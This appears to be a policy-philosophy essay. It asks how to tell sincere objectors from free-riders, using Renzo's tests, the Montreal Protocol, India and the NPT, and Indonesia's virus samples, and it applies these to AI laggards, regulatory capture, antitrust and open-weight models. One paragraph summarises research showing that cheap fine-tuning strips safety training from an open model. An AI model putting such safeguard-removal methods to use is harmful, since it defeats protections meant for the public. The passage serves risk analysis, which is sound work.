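In practice, a sincere belief is hard to tell from a pretext, because people tend to believe what suits them. Renzo (2013), in *Fairness, self-deception and political obligation*, imagines a government that puts an antidote to a deadly virus into the water supply and taxes everyone for it. Anna refuses the antidote, expecting to die without it, and the government secretly gives it to her anyway. Renzo thinks that fairness doesn't require her to pay, since she wasn't trying to get something for nothing, but that she would owe the tax if she refused because she had found out about the secret policy.

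In the difficult version, Anna considers herself honest but would rather not pay the tax. She dwells on her strong immune system and on the people who doubt that the virus is dangerous, until she really believes she doesn't need the antidote. Renzo thinks she owes the tax in this case too. A developer could convince itself that AI risk is low in much the same way, by reading skeptics more carefully than incident reports.

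Renzo therefore asks whether the person would still refuse without the beliefs distorted by the wish to free-ride, if everything else stayed the same. Anna wouldn't, so her refusal doesn't release her. The test concerns only that wish. Renzo's Carl believes that he doesn't need an army because he likes to think he can defend himself. He is fooling himself too, but out of pride, so he isn't exploiting anybody. By the same reasoning, a government that overrates its own engineers out of national pride isn't free-riding, though it may be just as dangerous.

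The test needs some adjustment for laggards. Renzo assumes that the scheme divides its burdens fairly, which objectors deny, and he writes mostly about people who say they don't want the benefit, while objectors usually do. The equivalent test for objectors is whether they would still think the terms unfair if they had nothing to gain by thinking so.

The objection must also be one the refuser actually holds. Renzo considers Philip, who rejects national defense to avoid paying for it. Without that motive, Philip would have been a pacifist and rejected it on principle. Renzo suspects that a world in which Philip is a pacifist is too different from ours to show what he owes in this one. Likewise, a company that refuses restraint to save money can't excuse itself with a principle it would have held if it had been a different sort of company.

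Renzo admits that nobody can observe what a refuser would believe in other circumstances, so he adds a duty to give reasons. If a benefit is so important that we can presume everyone wants it, anyone who won't contribute must give plausible reasons. If they can't, others may treat them as if they owed a contribution, even though a few of them don't. The reasons only have to persuade others that the refuser isn't exploiting them, not that the refuser is right.

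Renzo compares the objector to a passenger who has lost her train ticket. Making her pay twice is hard on her, but if the company took every passenger's word, more people would travel free, and those who paid would begin to wonder why they should. He thinks an objector needs better reasons for refusing when the scheme's benefit is more important and harder to obtain without it. When the benefit is a lower risk of catastrophe, a developer seems to need very good reasons to refuse.

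But leading developers are rivals of the laggards, unlike a train company and its passengers. The leaders gain by finding a laggard's reasons implausible, so somebody else should judge them. The duty to explain a refusal also favors refusers with lawyers and policy staff. Renzo accepts that some sincere people will lose out because they can't explain themselves well, and a developer with six employees is more likely to be among them than a government is.

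### Five things an outsider can observe

Although motives are hidden, an objector and a free-rider should behave differently over time. We can expect an objector to

1. name the term it thinks unfair;
2. propose terms it would accept;
3. keep the rules it doesn't dispute;
4. join when others mend the term;
5. have held the same view when its own position was different.

A free-rider can easily find an unfair term to object to, because any substantial set of rules is probably unfair to someone. It helps to check whether the complaint accounts for everything the developer refuses to do. An objection to the price of audits, for example, explains a refusal to pay for them but not a refusal to report accidents.

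A counterproposal is more useful because the others can accept it. A refuser can fake one by demanding something it knows nobody will grant, such as that the leaders first delete their best models. It can also offer a contribution that mainly suits itself. In one of Klosko's examples, a woman who dislikes driving writes her neighbors a poem to repay them for taking the children to school. But Klosko thinks a guest at a potluck supper may ask to play the cello instead of bringing a dish, because the hosts can say no. Similarly, a laggard that offers research instead of restraint is more credible if it lets someone else decide whether the research is enough. A very large demand may still be sincere, because correcting a serious unfairness may require it.

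Keeping the undisputed rules while the argument continues is better evidence of sincerity because it requires some sacrifice. A free-rider can still pass this test by disputing every burdensome rule and keeping the ones it would have followed anyway. A sincere refuser can also fail it. Workers on strike withhold all their labor, not only the part they consider underpaid, because that gives them leverage. A refuser with no vote and little money may have no leverage except withholding all cooperation.

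We can usually learn the most from how a refuser responds once the disputed term is fixed. Kelsall gives the example of a Muslim who worries that a vaccine may not be halal. If his faith leader shows that it is, he can no longer refuse on that ground. If he then raises a second objection, and after that a third, we may doubt that any of them was his reason. Refusers can avoid this test by keeping their complaints vague, or appear to pass it by joining and then cheating. Asking for a full list of objections in advance makes it harder to stay vague, and inspection makes it harder to cheat. Some delay is reasonable, however, if the fix is a promise of money that hasn't arrived.

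Consistency is the hardest sign to fake, because a refuser can't change what it said before it knew whether it would be ahead or behind. But many refusers have only ever been in one position, so a good substitute is to look at how they treat those behind them. Nearly every laggard is ahead of somebody, and a company that wants allowances from the leaders should be willing to make them for smaller companies. A refuser that fails this test may still be sincere, since people often notice an unfairness only when they suffer from it. But its complaint seems to depend on its position, as a belief biased by self-interest would.

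A refuser's response to pressure, which Bradley and Navin use as evidence, is a less reliable sign than any of these. Free-riders join when a payment or penalty makes joining the better option for them, but an objector may also accept a payment as compensation for an unfair burden.

### The ozone treaty

Governments have refused international schemes on similar grounds, and in three cases the record is long enough to try the tests.

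The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Rich countries had to halve their consumption by 1998. Developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person could wait another ten years, but the treaty promised them no specific funding. China and India stayed out, arguing that rich countries had caused nearly all the damage and that poorer ones would now have to buy substitutes from companies in those same countries. Neither country used many CFCs yet, but both expected many of their people to buy refrigerators.

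China and India both made clear that they wanted financial help and access to the new technology. In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000 and kept the ten-year delay for developing countries. They also created a fund to pay the "agreed incremental costs" of switching. It had $160 million for its first three years and would receive up to $80 million more if China and India joined. Developing countries held half the seats on its executive committee. China joined the Protocol in June 1991 and India in June 1992. China had already accepted the Vienna Convention, the parent treaty on research and monitoring, in 1989, before the parties agreed to the fund.

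Writers on the treaty explain this differently. Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, presents the demand for money in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) largely as a matter of equity. The political scientists Elizabeth DeSombre and Joanne Kauffman, in a 1996 study of the fund, put more weight on bargaining power, since two countries that large could eventually have canceled out other countries' cuts. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett gives much of the credit to the Protocol's restrictions on trade with non-members, which made staying out costly. Indian companies had also recently invested in CFC plants. China and India joined soon after London, which fits all of these explanations. The timing is evidence against the view that they never meant to join, but it can't show that they would have refused a smaller fund only on principle.

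Their later record is mixed. By the late 1990s China was the world's largest producer of CFCs, while still drawing on the fund as a developing country. After 2012, emissions of one banned CFC rose again, and in 2019 atmospheric scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. Companies evading the law seem to have been responsible, and emissions fell after the government cracked down. Still, the episode shows why the test has to include whether a country complies with a treaty after joining it.

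### The nuclear treaty

India's refusal of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is harder to interpret. The treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognizes as nuclear powers only the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member gives up nuclear weapons and accepts inspections. The five promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline. India called the treaty discriminatory, and it plainly does treat countries differently. India exploded what it called a peaceful device in May 1974 and tested weapons in May 1998.

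India had long asked for equal limits on nuclear weapons. Jawaharlal Nehru proposed a halt to all nuclear tests in 1954, when India was nowhere near conducting one. In 1988 Rajiv Gandhi presented the United Nations with a plan under which all nuclear powers would disarm by 2010 and countries close to having a bomb would promise not to build one. The plan would have bound India, but the nuclear powers were very unlikely to accept it. According to later accounts by Indian insiders, Gandhi approved work on deliverable weapons within about a year. Either the plan was a cover for developing weapons, or he meant it and gave up when the nuclear powers ignored him.

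India followed some of the rules it didn't dispute. As far as anyone knows, it never helped another country build a bomb. But it made its 1974 device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and Canada broke off nuclear cooperation.

Historians disagree about how much the treaty's unfairness mattered. Sumit Ganguly, in *India's Pathway to Pokhran II* (1999), stresses the danger from China and Pakistan. China had defeated India in a war in 1962 and tested its first bomb in 1964. India sought guarantees of protection from the great powers in 1967 but didn't get what it wanted. George Perkovich, in *India's Nuclear Bomb* (1999), gives more weight to domestic politics, the ambitions of India's nuclear scientists and the wish for international standing. On either account, India's complaint about discrimination could have been sincere without being its main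 reason for building the weapons.

India's later choices are evidence that it was not purely an objector. In 1996 it rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests by any country, although Nehru had proposed much the same thing. It complained that the treaty set no date for disarmament and let advanced powers keep improving their weapons in laboratories. That was a serious point, but it was also a new condition. In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers exempted India from their rule against trading with countries that refuse full inspections, and India put more of its civilian reactors under inspection in return. India thus accepted special treatment after objecting to it for forty years. In 2017, 122 countries adopted a treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone on equal terms. India, like every other country with nuclear weapons, had stayed away from the talks. It said they belonged in another UN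 forum.

### The virus samples

For decades, under an informal system, countries had sent influenza viruses free of charge to laboratories working with the World Health Organization (WHO), which tracked dangerous strains and supplied viruses to vaccine manufacturers. Early in 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu, which had killed more people there than in any other country. An Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, and Indonesia expected rich countries to buy up the supply in a pandemic. It also pointed to WHO guidance from 2005, under which the laboratories needed the sending country's permission to pass samples on.

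Indonesia wanted a share of the benefits and contracts to govern the use of samples. In May 2011 WHO's members adopted a framework that provides roughly this. Vaccine manufacturers that want the viruses must choose at least two commitments from a list, which includes donating at least 10 percent of their pandemic vaccine to WHO and reserving at least 10 percent for WHO at affordable prices. Each year, companies also contribute a sum equal to half the network's running costs. Indonesia shared viruses again, and WHO's later lists of candidate vaccine viruses include one from Indonesia dated 2011.

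In the meantime, Indonesia withheld more than its complaint covered. Laboratories also use virus samples to warn every country about dangerous mutations, and Indonesia did not object to that use. In 2008 its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, also stopped announcing deaths promptly. But that year Indonesia agreed to put genetic sequences of its viruses in a public database, so other countries still got some warning.

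Accounts of Indonesia's motives vary widely. Richard Holbrooke, a former American diplomat, and Laurie Garrett, a writer on global health, argued in the *Washington Post* in 2008 that the country's claim to own its viruses endangered everybody. Supari suggested in a book that samples might end up in American biological weapons, which made the rest of her case easier to dismiss. Endang Sedyaningsih was an Indonesian scientist who later succeeded her as minister. In 2008 she and her colleagues presented that case as one about trust and equity. The political scientist Stefan Elbe argued in 2010 that rich countries had made the samples more valuable for bargaining by treating influenza as a security threat. Indonesia also signed a memorandum with the American company Baxter in February 2007 on producing a vaccine. The deal might have protected Indonesians, but it did nothing for other poor countries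 with the same grievance.

| Test | China and India on CFCs | India on nuclear weapons | Indonesia on virus samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the unfair term | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proposed acceptable terms | Yes | Yes, but with little chance of success | Yes |
| Kept the undisputed rules | China partly, India less clearly | Partly | Only in small part |
| Joined when others mended the term | Yes, within two years | Nobody mended it | Shared again |
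| Held the same view in another position | Doubtful for China | Mostly not, once it had weapons | Little evidence |

All three disputes produced a clear complaint and a counterproposal, so those two tests hardly distinguish between them. They differ most in what happened next. The parties to the ozone treaty offered China and India better terms and found out whether the two countries would join. Nobody tested India this way in the nuclear case, and historians still argue about its motives. If a term really is unfair, the leaders can test a refuser by fixing it, and they give up only an advantage they shouldn't have had.

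### Paying a hold-out

Better terms can also reward a hold-out, a developer that could fairly have joined without them, and everyone watching then learns to refuse too. But a developer that bargains hard may be sincere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes conflicts in which everybody prefers some agreement to none but each side prefers a different one, and two sincere parties can easily get stuck in such a conflict.

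Suppose the leaders' restraint is worth 2 units to a laggard that stays outside the scheme. If the laggard joins, it gains 1 more unit of safety but loses 6 by slowing down, while the leaders together gain 12. Its joining produces a total gain of 13 units against a loss of 6, but without a payment the laggard ends up 3 units worse off than if the scheme had never existed.

A payment of 3 would make up that loss. The laggard will still hold out for 5, because it can get 2 by staying outside. The leaders would be better off paying anything up to 12. In a payment of 5, the last 2 units only compensate the laggard for giving up its free ride, and anything above 5 is a share of the leaders' gain. The laggard may deserve such a share, since a payment of 3 leaves it with no gain from a scheme that benefits everyone else. But it should then argue for a fair division, and what counts as fair should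 not depend on whether the laggard could wreck the scheme.

The difficulty grows when a scheme needs several refusers to join. Suppose it needs four, each of whom would lose 3 units by joining, while the leaders would gain 20. The leaders could compensate all four for 12 and keep 8. But any one of the four can block the scheme, and if each demands 6, the total of 24 exceeds the leaders' gain and the scheme fails, even though a bargain that suited everyone was possible.

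Paying people to stop a harm can also encourage them to create it. Under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, factories in developing countries earned carbon credits for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product of making a refrigerant. Michael Wara, a legal scholar, estimated in *Nature* in 2007 that the credits would bring in about €4.7 billion for work that would cost less than €100 million. Factories could earn more from the credits than from the refrigerant, which gave them a reason to make more refrigerant just to destroy the by-product. Without any threats from the factories, the scheme paid them what the reduction was worth to the buyers instead of what it cost, like paying 12 in the example when 5 would do.

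To tell compensation from extortion, we need to know what the refuser would otherwise have done. Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion" distinguishes threats from offers by comparing them with the normal course of events, or with what morality requires. A developer that gives up a model it was already building, and had every right to build, can ask for compensation. A developer that starts a dangerous project so that others will pay it to stop is making a threat. The case is harder when a developer was already building the model but had no right to impose the danger. Others may be wise to pay it to stop, but they don't owe it the money, just as we don't owe a factory money for no longer poisoning a river. Leading developers that built similar models under no restraint are badly placed to make this argument against those behind them, but the people at risk can make it against both.

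The ozone fund handled much of this reasonably well. It paid the costs of switching, and a committee in which neither side could outvote the other decided what those costs were. The restrictions on trade with outsiders also weakened the bargaining position of hold-outs. In the example, a penalty of 2 for staying outside would reduce the payment the laggard needs from 5 to 3. But penalties work just as well against a sincere objector, so it matters that others fix the unfair terms before imposing penalties.

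The Montreal Protocol gave many developing countries a reason to use more CFCs through 1997, because their later cuts started from their average use between 1995 and 1997, or from 0.3 kilograms per person if that was lower. A pacing agreement that measured lagging developers' restraint against their future plans would have the same weakness, since a developer can easily enlarge its plans.

The fund was also open to any developing country that met the same conditions, including those that had not held out. Mexico, which in 1988 became the first country to ratify the Protocol, could draw on the fund just as India could. If the money had gone only to countries that held out, the next treaty would have had very few early members.

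## Start-ups and open-weight developers

Companies that lag behind the leaders often defend refusing safety restraints by accusing the leaders of regulatory capture. The accusation is most convincing when it doesn't claim that anyone is lying about the danger. The companies proposing the rules would gain from them, large companies can follow them more easily than small ones, and the experts who would check compliance have close ties to the companies they would check. A leading company could sincerely fear its own technology and still favor, perhaps without noticing, the safety rules that hurt its rivals most.

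In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Karpf (2026) makes roughly this case. He thinks Amodei is sincere but that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which already does the testing it wants to make compulsory. He is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Supervisors can do their job inside banks because banks must by law admit them and face fines for misconduct. Evaluators who come by invitation and earn far less than the staff around them may soon want jobs at the company they are evaluating. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed. A legal duty to admit evaluators, which Amodei proposed in November, would answer part of this criticism, though much would still depend on who chose and paid them.

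### The accusers and their interests

David Sacks ran AI policy at the White House until March 2026 and now chairs the president's council of science advisers. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he objects less to a slowdown than to the antitrust waiver and approval process that the leading developers want from the government. The approval process would replace product liability, the rule that companies pay for the harm their products do. Amodei's November outline partly addresses this second objection by keeping companies liable even when they follow the rules.

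Sacks is also a venture capitalist. In late 2025 the *New York Times* reported that he still held hundreds of stakes in companies with ties to AI, though his spokeswoman denied any conflict of interest. He also doubts the danger. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Someone who thinks the risk is small will consider almost any burden excessive, so better terms might not persuade him.

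Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accepts much more. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published the day after Amodei's September essay, he writes that AI needs guardrails and that cyberattacks are getting cheaper faster than defenses are improving. He calls the leaders a cartel because a few companies would both write the rules and decide how fast the technology advances.

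Gomez has a business reason to say so. Cohere sells itself as an alternative to American AI companies for governments and businesses that don't want to depend on them. It saw a surge of interest when the United States blocked Anthropic's latest models in June (Riehl, 2026, *Cohere sees "huge" inbound after the US blocks Anthropic's latest models*). Cohere agreed in April to acquire the German company Aleph Alpha, and Fortune (2026) puts the combined company's value at around $20 billion.

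Investors and suppliers have interests too. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, names the venture capitalist Bill Gurley among those who warn that a slowdown arranged by the leaders could preserve their lead. Another investor, Gavin Baker, thinks Amodei is surely sincere and that his proposals would also help his own business. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Satya Nadella of Microsoft favor open-weight models. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies build and run their own models, and Microsoft rents out computers to run them. In July Huang published a letter supporting open-weight AI. Cohere and many of the industry's biggest companies signed it, but Anthropic didn't, according to Nichols (2026), in *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*.

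The accusation may still be true despite this, just as the danger may be real even though Anthropic has a commercial interest. A bigger difficulty is that the accusers want opposite things. Sacks wants the government to do less, while Karpf wants it to write and enforce the rules itself because he doesn't trust the industry to. If Karpf is right, a laggard that fears regulatory capture should ask for a stronger and more independent regulator, which would probably restrain the laggard too.

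Gomez's best historical example supports the same conclusion. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission recognized three credit-rating agencies without publishing criteria by which others could qualify. Bond issuers paid for their own ratings. Twenty-five years later there were still only three agencies, and they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. Gomez omits that the commission had recognized four more in the meantime, which mergers then absorbed, but his worry about having only a few approved evaluators is reasonable. Congress addressed this problem in 2006 by setting out how any agency could register, rather than by abolishing ratings. A government that licenses AI evaluators could likewise publish its criteria from the start. It would also have to change who pays the evaluators, which the 2006 law did not do for rating agencies.

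### Permission to agree on speed

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without considering their benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. A promise among rivals to improve their products more slowly looks uncomfortably like the first kind, so Amodei asked in September for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations.

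Six days later, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They built the case almost entirely from public statements, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. Altman had said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption, and the next day its policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs argue a slowdown could harm people who pay for subscriptions. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. They still have to prove an agreement, and an executive can praise a competitor's essay without promising to slow down.

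The companies have also approached Congress and regulators about an exemption that Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes as broad, which sounds like considerably more than Amodei's narrow waiver. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubts the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and less antitrust law, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. But the two requests are compatible, because a company may want a law that binds everyone and permission to coordinate until Congress passes one.

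A smaller exemption is already before Congress. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a July bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would let AI companies share information about threats such as distillation. As described, the bill wouldn't cover an agreement about speed.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust specialists whether safety cooperation needs special protection from antitrust law. Hardly any wanted Congress to write an exemption, but many wanted guidance, such as letters in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan.

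One specialist said that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. In a case that reached the Supreme Court in 1988, makers of steel conduit for electrical wiring had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its electrical code. Another specialist cited a 1978 case that is even more awkward for the leading AI developers. An engineers' society had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court held that nobody may defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

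Justice Department guidance may not protect AI developers that agree to slow down, because private plaintiffs could still sue. A statute limiting the speed of AI development would be legally safer. Companies that obey a law aren't conspiring, and courts generally allow competitors to lobby for one together. A statute would also give lagging developers a chance to be heard, which private talks among the leaders wouldn't. People who oppose an antitrust exemption because they fear a cartel therefore don't have the same reason to oppose such a statute.

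### The disputes of 2023 and 2024

Critics made this accusation before anyone proposed pacing. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who invests in AI start-ups, said that large companies were stirring up fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. That month Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture, which Hassabis denied.

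The following year, California's bill SB 1047 proposed rules for models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them over serious harm. Open-weight developers objected that they couldn't shut down copies on other people's computers. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, limited the requirement to copies that a developer still controlled, but Meta, Ng and many investors went on opposing the bill. This counts somewhat against them, since a refuser with a fair objection should join once others fix the term it objected to. But they also had other complaints, including their possible liability for what other people did with a released model.

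OpenAI and Google opposed this bill, although it should have suited leading developers if they wanted rules to hold back their competitors. Anthropic asked for changes, including less power for the state to act before any harm had occurred, and then said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. People who suspect regulatory capture can answer that leaders support only the rules they choose themselves. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, because both support and opposition would then confirm it.

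### What experts fear and where the money goes

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about which policies would amount to regulatory capture, which companies were influencing policy, and how. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favored some goals over others, and less about it keeping small competitors out. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting as a channel of influence, 13 advocacy, and 10 influence over academic research.

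Seventeen interviews can't measure how much influence companies have, and these took place well before anyone proposed the current rules. But they correct the usual picture of regulatory capture, in which an industry writes a law to suit itself. An industry that persuades a government to do nothing has captured it just as surely. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) take a similarly broad view in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They searched news coverage of major AI events and found 27 known patterns of corporate influence, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*.

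*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), following the philosopher Thomas Metcalf, gives three good reasons to expect some capture of either kind: the technology changes quickly, companies know far more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. But *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out in recent decades, although it raises other concerns about a central AI regulator.

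The leaders' record is uneven. In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate for an agency that would license powerful models. A month later *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to lighten the AI Act. In 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", and OpenAI asked for federal relief from state AI laws. Anthropic has been more consistent, opposing a ten-year ban on such state laws in 2025 and then endorsing California's SB 53. There are some grounds for doubting OpenAI's sudden enthusiasm for restraint, but its earlier lobbying was for weaker rules, not for rules that would keep others out.

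Most of the known political money has also gone toward weaker or fewer rules. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state AI laws and wants a single national framework, says it raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, a leading developer. In February 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections to help candidates friendly to the AI industry. That month Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. These figures stop early in an election year and leave out ordinary lobbying and donations by safety-minded philanthropists. Still, they make it hard to believe that a richer lobby has shut companies resisting regulation out of the debate.

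Companies also influence research in the same direction. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that five of the 17 people who wrote a well-known call for "evidence-based" AI policy, including a vice president at Meta, had undisclosed ties to companies that future rules might affect. Gomez also wants standards based on evidence. That is sensible, but it becomes a way of refusing restraint if the evidence can arrive only after the harm.

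### When a safety rule also helps the leaders

DuPont made more CFCs than any other company and fought limits on them for years, but in 1986 it endorsed an international limit. It was well placed to sell substitutes, so the Montreal Protocol probably suited it better than it suited many of its competitors. The Protocol still protected the ozone layer. The economist Bruce Yandle called alliances between those who profit from a rule and those who support it on principle "bootleggers and Baptists", after the two groups that liked bans on Sunday alcohol sales.

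Restraint in AI could make people safer by reducing competition. In Gan's model of competing companies, each additional rival makes every company race harder. The risk of catastrophe is 53 percent with two companies, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. In this model, a rule that drove one of three companies out of business would lower the risk by 22 percentage points, and the two survivors would divide its market.

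But a common rule works better than exclusion in the same model. If all three companies stayed and the rule delayed them by at most a year, the risk would fall to 47 percent. The best common rule without that limit would lower it to 6 percent. So the safety argument for excluding a competitor is weak if a rule can bind everyone instead. Gan also leaves out what customers lose when they have fewer companies to buy from, which makes exclusion look better than it is.

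A practical test for capture is whether a rule would protect safety just as well without the part that favors the leaders. Inspections would work at least as well if any qualified organization could become an evaluator. Limits could be just as strict if laggards and government officials attended the talks about speed. A leader's resistance to such changes is better evidence of capture than its profits are. Some advantages are harder to remove because, for example, meeting high security standards takes money and skilled people.

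### Models that nobody can recall

Open-weight developers have a separate claim to better terms. They say that rules designed for models running on a company's own computers don't suit models that anyone can download. They are right, but part of the mismatch comes from the danger these models pose. The first layer of the White House Accord has companies monitor their models after release. A company can monitor how customers use its own service, but it can't see what people do with downloaded copies, fix a fault in all of them or take them back.

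People who download a model can also remove its safeguards. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish undid most of the safety training in one of Meta's models with a single graphics processor and less than $200. One partial remedy is to leave dangerous information out of the training data, as Kyle O'Brien and colleagues did with text about dangerous biology in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). Their model resisted 10,000 steps of further training on such text, but it could still use dangerous information that a user supplied.

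In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, the danger they add to what people could already do with closed models and the internet. That year the US government's telecommunications agency found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring them. Both positions made sense for the models of 2024, but they are less reassuring now that AI agents can break into outside companies' systems, because an open model with that ability lets attackers work without any company monitoring them.

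Open release also has benefits. Independent researchers can examine an open model's inner workings, and small companies can adapt it cheaply. Gomez warns in Fortune (2026) that if a handful of companies control the main models, one corporate policy change or political dispute can cut whole countries off. Nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, which makes an open release dependable but also dangerous.

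A rough example shows how much this permanence can matter. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of having a dangerous use nobody has noticed, which does 10 units of harm a month once people find it. If a closed developer withdraws the model after a month, the expected harm is 0.5 units. If copies of an open model keep doing harm for 24 months, until defenses catch up, the expected harm is 12 units. Now suppose the open developer first runs the model on its own computers for six months, which reveals the danger four times out of five. If it cancels the release whenever it finds the danger, the expected harm falls to 2.8 units.

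A delay of that kind burdens an open-weight developer more than a closed one, but the example suggests that the difference can be fair and that a complete ban may be more than safety requires. A laggard might even need a shorter trial, because a closed model of similar ability has often been in use for months before the laggard's is ready. That helps only if the leaders share what they learned, so open-weight developers can reasonably demand this information in return for accepting a delay. A developer that wants no special restraint is asking the public to bear the extra risk. It can argue that the benefits of openness make up for that risk, but someone else should judge whether they do.

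### How openness could slow the race

In Gan's model, if every company published all its capability findings at once, the three companies would slow to the pace of the best common rule without anyone ordering them to. Gan calls this kind of publishing the ideal form of open source. The commercial prize would stay the same size, but moving faster would no longer help a company win it.

The argument has two steps:

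1. Each company's discoveries immediately belong to all three, so nobody can get ahead. Each has a one-third chance of the prize whatever it does.
2. When companies work separately, one that speeds up arrives sooner by the full amount but adds only a third of the danger that would come if all three sped up. When they share everything, its extra research brings everyone's arrival forward by a third as much as if all three had done it, and adds a third of the danger. It weighs the two in the same proportion as the industry would.

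If the companies stopped competing for the prize but kept their research separate, the risk would fall from 75 to 12 percent. If they shared everything, it would fall to 6 percent. Free-riding is useful here because each company leaves the dangerous work to the others. Economists normally object to it because people do too little research when others can copy it for free.

The result depends on every company publishing, including the leaders. A laggard that publishes alone gives the leaders its discoveries and gets nothing back, so the race continues. Publication also has to be complete and immediate. Gan notes that a delay gives the publisher a head start and that private research brings back the motive to race. Gan also notes that foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out, can read published findings too.

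Gan's model gives no support to releasing dangerous weights, for two reasons. First, competitors need to know how a company trained its AI in order to keep up, and the company can release the weights without publishing that. Second, the danger in Gan's model is that developers lose control of their own AI, not that criminals misuse a downloaded copy. Gan's model does give some support to having the leaders share their methods with one another and with the laggards, a proposal the leaders might like much less.

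### Meta and Cohere

Meta is far richer than most start-ups but trails the leaders, and it has both refused a set of safety rules and helped to write one. In July 2025 the European Commission received the final code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary and gives developers a recognized way to show they comply with the AI Act. Independent experts drafted it, with comments from about a thousand participants. It has chapters on transparency, copyright and safety, but the safety chapter applies only to models that the Act treats as a systemic risk.

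OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code, and so did two much smaller developers that release open weights, Cohere and the French company Mistral. Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and complained that the copyright rules went too far. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Meta signed none of it, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta was refusing a particular promise rather than all restraint, since it still had to obey the Act.

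Fourteen months later Meta had changed sides. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports, citing several people familiar with the matter, that Zuckerberg thought of the White House Accord after talking to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner. He then circulated a draft, which Huang and administration officials helped shape. Microsoft and Amazon came to the lunch where the others agreed to it, but did not sign.

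Meta lagged behind the leading companies, yet it wrote the Accord's rules and they accepted them. This weakens the claim that laggards have no say, at least for a laggard as rich as Meta. The Accord is also a good test of the accusers' consistency. If it is wrong for companies to write their own rules, the Accord is a clear example, yet Sacks welcomed it as the companies taking responsibility. Perhaps he objects more to being bound by the rules than to who writes them.

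The five tests from the ozone, nuclear and virus cases give different results for Meta's refusal of the code and Cohere's objection to pacing.

| Test | Meta on the EU code | Cohere on pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Named the unfair term | Only in general terms | Yes |
| Proposed acceptable terms | Not clearly in 2025; the Accord in 2026 | Standards based on evidence, with more participants |
| Kept the undisputed rules | Partly | Mostly |
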